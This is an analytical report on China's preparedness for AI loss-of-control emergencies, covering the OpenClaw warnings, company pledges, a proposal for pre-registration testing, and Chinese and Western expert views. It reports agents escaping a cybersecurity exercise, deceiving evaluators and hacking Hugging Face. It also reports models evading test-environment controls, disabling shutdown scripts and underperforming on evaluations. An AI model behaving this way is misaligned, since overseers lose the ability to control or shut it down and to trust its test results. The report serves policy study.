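Chinese authorities had to respond in early 2026 when technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that OpenClaw's continuous operation, autonomous decisions and access to outside resources could lead to unauthorised actions. In March CNCERT warned that the agent could misunderstand a user and "completely delete important information such as emails and core production data".

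Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators also moved to restrict OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security. The state-backed China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) advised organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour in real time and shut them down as soon as they found a risk.

The OpenClaw episode is the best public evidence of how the system works under pressure. Officials recognised an operational loss of control as a danger, issued warnings within weeks and limited the agent's use where the state had most to lose. They used ordinary cybersecurity tools, and acted before the May guidelines on agents existed. But organisations could decline to install OpenClaw or remove it, so the episode did not test whether officials could contain an agent that resisted removal or had already spread beyond the organisations they were warning.

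### What companies have promised and published

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release, to keep testing them afterwards and to fix risks promptly. An updated version, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, added five signatories and a pledge to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". The pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote include no threshold at which a company would stop development or notify the government.

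The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further that month with a voluntary framework for managing frontier risks. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that more safeguards are needed, and its "red lines" can lead a developer to restrict further development or release. The framework includes thresholds for loss of control.

Companies have published little evidence that they keep their promises. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without releasing the results. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. Companies outside China also broke this promise, and eight of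 the 20 signatories worldwide had not published a framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

The three-of-13 figure may now be out of date. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department, that GLM-5.3 had a staged release and that Kimi had curbed its models' use for cyber offence. These are signs of more safety work, but none amounts to publishing evaluation results. Concordia AI's testing in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. The Straits Times reported that a Chinese model got past the controls of a British test environment in August 2026.

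State-affiliated testers know more than they publish. In July 2025 CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, and some of its tests have found high risks. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most of the results are anonymised, so customers usually cannot tell which model did badly. Regulators may know, and so may be better informed than the public record shows.

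### Drills, plans and a channel to Washington

The closest thing to a national exercise on public record is a test that CNCERT reported in September 2025. It recruited 559 security researchers to attack 15 AI products from ten Chinese companies. They found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree (*人工智能月刊*, 2025). Such a test helps with prevention by finding weaknesses before criminals do, but it does not rehearse a response, in which officials would have to decide who takes charge, whom to warn and what to switch off.

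Zhang and colleagues review China's arrangements for AI emergencies and describe no national plan or drill for a loss of control over AI, though one may exist. Governments often keep security exercises secret, and CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) observes that China's standards body has recently become less transparent. A ministry could also have rehearsed such a scenario in a wider cybersecurity drill without publicly mentioning AI.

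Proposals for joint action with other countries are easier to find. A report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the CAC, recommends cross-border early warning and international emergency protocols, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Once governments identified a catastrophic risk, they could activate the protocols to suspend dangerous experiments and halt model deployment.

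In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could give one government a way to warn another, which the Action Plan lacks. Its value in an emergency would depend on whether the two sides had agreed which incidents to report, how quickly and to whom. It would also depend on what each government learned from its own companies. For example, a Chinese company that graded its runaway agent at Level 4 might not tell Beijing in time for Beijing to warn Washington.

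## What Chinese scholars and Western analysts say

Several scientists with access to the Chinese government want stronger emergency arrangements than it has built so far. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all policy in China comes from Xi and that prominent thinkers help inspire and frame it, so these scientists' views matter. However, their views are evidence of what people near the government have urged, which may be well ahead of what ministries have done.

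### The Venice statement

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), an unofficial series that began in 2023. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warned that loss of human control or malicious use of advanced AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. As a first step, it asked every state to set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would write a global contingency plan together and commit to registering models, reporting incidents and setting tripwires, which are danger signs chosen in advance to trigger a response.

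Some of the Chinese signatories have unusually good access to the government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, received a letter from Xi congratulating him on 20 years of work in China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told China Media Project that Yao was among the computer scientists officials listen to most. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. He also co-wrote a 2021 article on reforming emergency management. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, as signatories. They all signed as individuals, without committing the government to anything.

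The influence of these meetings is hard to judge. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who helped convene them, said in the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), that many governments, including China's, had used the statements to write policy. The Venice statement can hardly have shaped Framework 1.0, which TC260 published the day after the meeting ended. The Beijing statement of March 2024 is a more likely influence. The scientists proposed banning systems that could copy themselves, seek power or deceive their creators, and they presented the idea to senior Chinese officials. The takeover clause in Framework 1.0 resembles this list, although the idea was already common among AI safety researchers.

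China already had versions of two of the Venice measures. Providers of public generative AI services register with regulators, and network operators report serious incidents. The larger gap is the lack of tripwires, because the Response Guidelines don't make a dangerous ability, as opposed to damage, a trigger for action.

### Zeng Yi on agents that escaped

By September 2026, Chinese scholars had a real incident to discuss. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity exercise, deceived their evaluators and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who attended United Nations side events on AI that month, said people could now investigate risks they had previously explored only through scenarios. Liu Dian of Fudan University raised the possibility of an agent disrupting a city's traffic lights but did not consider it imminent. Both spoke in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？*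 (2026), a report carried by Qingzhou's municipal broadcaster, 青州广电.

Zeng Yi of Renmin University gave the fullest explanation in the same report. Zeng also works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. In his account, the agents meant no harm. The models had learned from the internet's many examples of people solving problems by unethical means, and no one had effectively taught them which methods were unacceptable. Zeng called this the real risk of AI. His explanation does not assume that the models want power, so it is closer to the operational sense of loss of control than to a takeover.

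Zeng believed that better guardrails and outside supervision would have prevented most such escapes. He criticized both the companies and the governments of the countries where the escapes happened. He argued that companies cannot be relied on to police themselves, partly because they don't know all the latest risks. He wanted neutral third parties to monitor them and give governments an objective view. This would also address a weakness in China, where companies grade their own incidents. Zeng could presumably make this point more easily on Chinese media about an American company than about a Chinese one.

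Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), which had contributions from CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and many foreign experts. For risks with severe and irreversible consequences, it recommends testing models before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance, and ensuring that people can take over or shut down a system. Zeng's team also used public information to assess 24 countries' readiness. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the gaps were especially clear in emergency response and cross-border exercises. China is therefore far from the only country with little public evidence on these points.

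### Experts who explain the Framework

Chinese regulators often publish or encourage expert commentaries on new policies. According to The Straits Times, one on the CAC's website explained that the 2025 principle on preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. The writer mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose". The regulator evidently accepted reading the principle as covering an AI takeover, but the commentary is weak evidence that anyone had planned for one.

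Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, read the 2025 edition similarly. Sheehan and Singer quote his view that the edition brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, including AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable behaviour by AI.

Wen Yuheng focuses more on compliance and sees the non-binding Framework as a benchmark for regulators. He told China's state broadcaster on 16 September 2026 that companies that followed it would also earn more trust from customers, and described the three editions as governance by "small, quick steps" (小步快跑). The Framework is incomplete as a benchmark for emergencies because it sets no standard for how fast a company must be able to stop a model.

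### Scholars with other priorities

Some Chinese scholars think unequal access to AI deserves more attention. Yao Xu leads a team at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a think tank at a state university. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), a report for the World AI Conference, the team argues that a few countries and companies control most of the computing power, data and models, and that without help, poorer countries could remain suppliers of data and buyers of other people's technology. The team calls security a "bottom-line issue" and wants clear red lines, but thinks governance must also make AI affordable and useful to more countries.

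This is a disagreement about priorities. The team can hold its view and still think a takeover is possible, because a country without reliable computing infrastructure has more immediate problems. The two aims also overlap, since the team says poorer countries need safety evaluation tools, and a government that can't test a model can't tell when to issue a warning.

The state of the evidence is another reason for caution. The World Internet Conference report ranks crime and misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing dangers because they are already doing harm. It includes loss of control among catastrophic risks, but describes the conditions that could trigger such risks as insufficiently understood. An official who accepted this ranking might reasonably spend more on preventing fraud and protecting infrastructure than on preparing for an AI takeover.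 In September 2026, the broadcaster CNA similarly described Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

### A proposal to test models before registration

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Chinese, British and American universities, offer the most detailed proposal for filling the gap. They compare emergency preparedness to fire safety and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. They call China's preparations underdeveloped mainly because of weaknesses in prevention. Regulators require assessments before release and reports after incidents, but most assessments concern content and ordinary security. No rule requires developers to reduce catastrophic risk throughout research and development.

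Their remedy builds on the registration that the Interim Measures already require. A provider would also have to submit a frontier safety policy that names several dangerous abilities beyond those of its current model and commits to safeguards for each. The required tests would be extended to catastrophic risks, perhaps using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing test suite. A provider would have to do both to register.

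Suppose a company set its threshold at a model that could copy itself to an outside server without help. It might promise to keep any such model offline, tighten access to the model's files and inform the regulator. The company would choose the threshold and safeguards during the first phase of emergency management, prevention and preparedness, then test each new model against the threshold during the second, monitoring and early warning. Zhang and colleagues compare this monitoring to an earthquake agency watching for tremors. It would provide a warning based on what a model can do, before the model had caused any damage.

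They admit several limits. The tests catch only dangers that someone has foreseen and can measure. The proposal depends heavily on good tests, well-chosen thresholds and companies keeping their word. Companies that audit themselves may hide problems, while government rules may be too rigid. The proposal also does little for the response and recovery phases, for which the team suggests other measures, such as having cloud providers cut off the hardware a runaway model needs.

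The proposal has two further difficulties. First, registration comes shortly before public release, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal exercise. A safety policy could require earlier tests, but a regulator who saw the results only at registration would learn of the danger too late. Second, TC260 itself now warns that some models recognise an evaluation and deliberately do worse, which would make a passed test less reliable evidence of safety. The proposal would still improve on current practice, in which a company can register a model without testing for these abilities.

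### How Western analysts judge China's seriousness

In August 2024, shortly before the first Framework appeared, Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress. A year later, he and Scott Singer saw Framework 2.0 as a sign of growing concern, noting that many of China's leading AI experts had worked on it, along with companies including Alibaba and Huawei. An appendix put human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI. For "extreme situations", the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

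Sheehan and Singer also considered whether the Framework was mainly diplomacy. TC260 published an English translation and presented the first edition as a way to carry out China's international initiative on AI governance, which supports that reading. But TC260 released the 2025 edition during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. They concluded that the audience was mostly domestic. This seems right for the Framework, which has already led to domestic standards, but it would be a mistake to extend it to the Action Plan.

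Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) were more guarded in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which looked at institutions, including the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). This government-backed network was launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and its leaders include Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (June 2025), the same researchers had called its creation a pivotal moment. By October they stressed that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for systems that might threaten humanity, but the association was not set up to do significant testing.

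The same article also reports progress. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had begun testing for dangers that few Chinese researchers had studied, such as strategic deception, and used software from the British government's AI safety institute. Elmgren and colleagues concluded that safety work in China was growing from a low base and remained secondary to economic development.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful. MIRI, an American research institute that fears superhuman AI could cause human extinction, cites Chinese support for international declarations and the warnings of Xue, Zeng and Yao. These signals are not fully independent, because all three men signed the Venice statement and help to lead CnAISDA. A long list of encouraging events may therefore reflect the persistence of a fairly small group.

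Readings of the 2026 edition were similarly mixed. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between the Chinese government and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, than people might assume, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thought China's centralised authority over infrastructure might help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. Leia Wang of Carnegie thought neither government appeared ready for a real loss of control. Su and Wang could both be right, because central authority would help officials disconnect a data centre quickly only if they knew which one to disconnect. Public documents give little sign that they have prepared to find out.

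### Whether guidance will become law

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the Framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would turn its voluntary guidance into rules. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after the Framework's first edition. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Chinese scholars recognise the pattern too. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Zeng, Liang and Zhang that traces a move from "soft law first" to a combination of soft and hard law.

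The labelling rules, however, concern content, where Chinese regulators have always been most willing to legislate. Zhang and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues, who found that China's binding AI rules share a concern with content safety, and an Asia Society paper that put control of information at the top of the government's implicit list of risks. Sheehan and Singer agree that this priority is unlikely to change. Warnings about long-term dangers have had less success. TC260 raised self-replication and biological weapons in one draft of the generative AI standard but later removed them.

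Rules on AI agents may come sooner than rules on AI takeover. Wang observed that in 2026 Beijing shifted from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does. Agents can delete a company's data or spend its money, so regulators can justify controlling them without settling whether AI might seize power. Such rules could still help guard against a takeover if they required developers to build in a way to stop an agent from outside.

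### Whether both countries mean the same thing by loss of control

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. They collected 430 passages on risks and governance, and rated the two countries' agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Agreement was strong on reliability and transparency to users, and moderate on dangerous capabilities. Both sides worried about chemical and biological weapons, but the Americans discussed self-replication and evasion of human control far more.

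The Chinese documents also treated some of these dangers differently. CAICT tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but listed this under illegal content, near gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than an internet search would. A model that refused forbidden questions might pass CAICT's test and still be capable of helping someone build a weapon.

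Siddiqui and colleagues gathered their documents in April 2024, before any edition of the Framework existed. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, especially President Biden's order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The gap they found has probably narrowed because of changes on both sides. Framework 3.0 describes AI systems disabling shutdown scripts and deceiving evaluators in much the same terms as Western researchers do.

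The West has no settled definition of loss of control either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear, common definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. California nevertheless requires large developers to report loss of control as a critical incident, while China's reporting thresholds depend on damage. Sheehan and Singer describe Beijing's fear as AI escaping human, "and therefore the party's", control. So Beijing, unlike California, might consider a model out of control if it spread banned political material, even if it obeyed its foreign owner perfectly.

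### Warning of the danger while refusing to slow down

TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. On the same day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the American debate about AI risk "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). President Trump also rejected a slowdown.

The two Chinese positions are easier to reconcile given what Beijing was being asked to accept. Amodei had proposed a worldwide "pacing of the frontier" that would require Chinese cooperation. The News International reports that he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, and supported export controls on advanced chips. To Chinese officials, this could easily look like a request to stay behind. Both positions appear in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China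 risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times in which Chinese experts blamed American race thinking but agreed that no winner could escape AI's risks.

Similar distrust exists inside Chinese laboratories. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it, and he saw no point in slowing down because other companies would carry on anyway. People in American laboratories can reason the same way about China, which helps explain why widespread worry has produced so little restraint.

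In September, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. His warning supports building stronger defences and, quite possibly, stronger Chinese models. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Hengesbaugh instead concludes from Chen's article that both countries have their own reasons to govern AI more strictly. Thorbecke wants both countries to slow the race and also suggests direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information, which would be useful even if neither country slowed down.

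A less generous explanation is that Beijing talks about safety while giving priority to growth. The latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main development strategy, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Refusing an American proposal fits either explanation, so Beijing's treatment of its own developers would be better evidence. It could adopt Zhang and colleagues' proposal without Washington's agreement and refuse to register a leading Chinese model that failed a test for loss of control.
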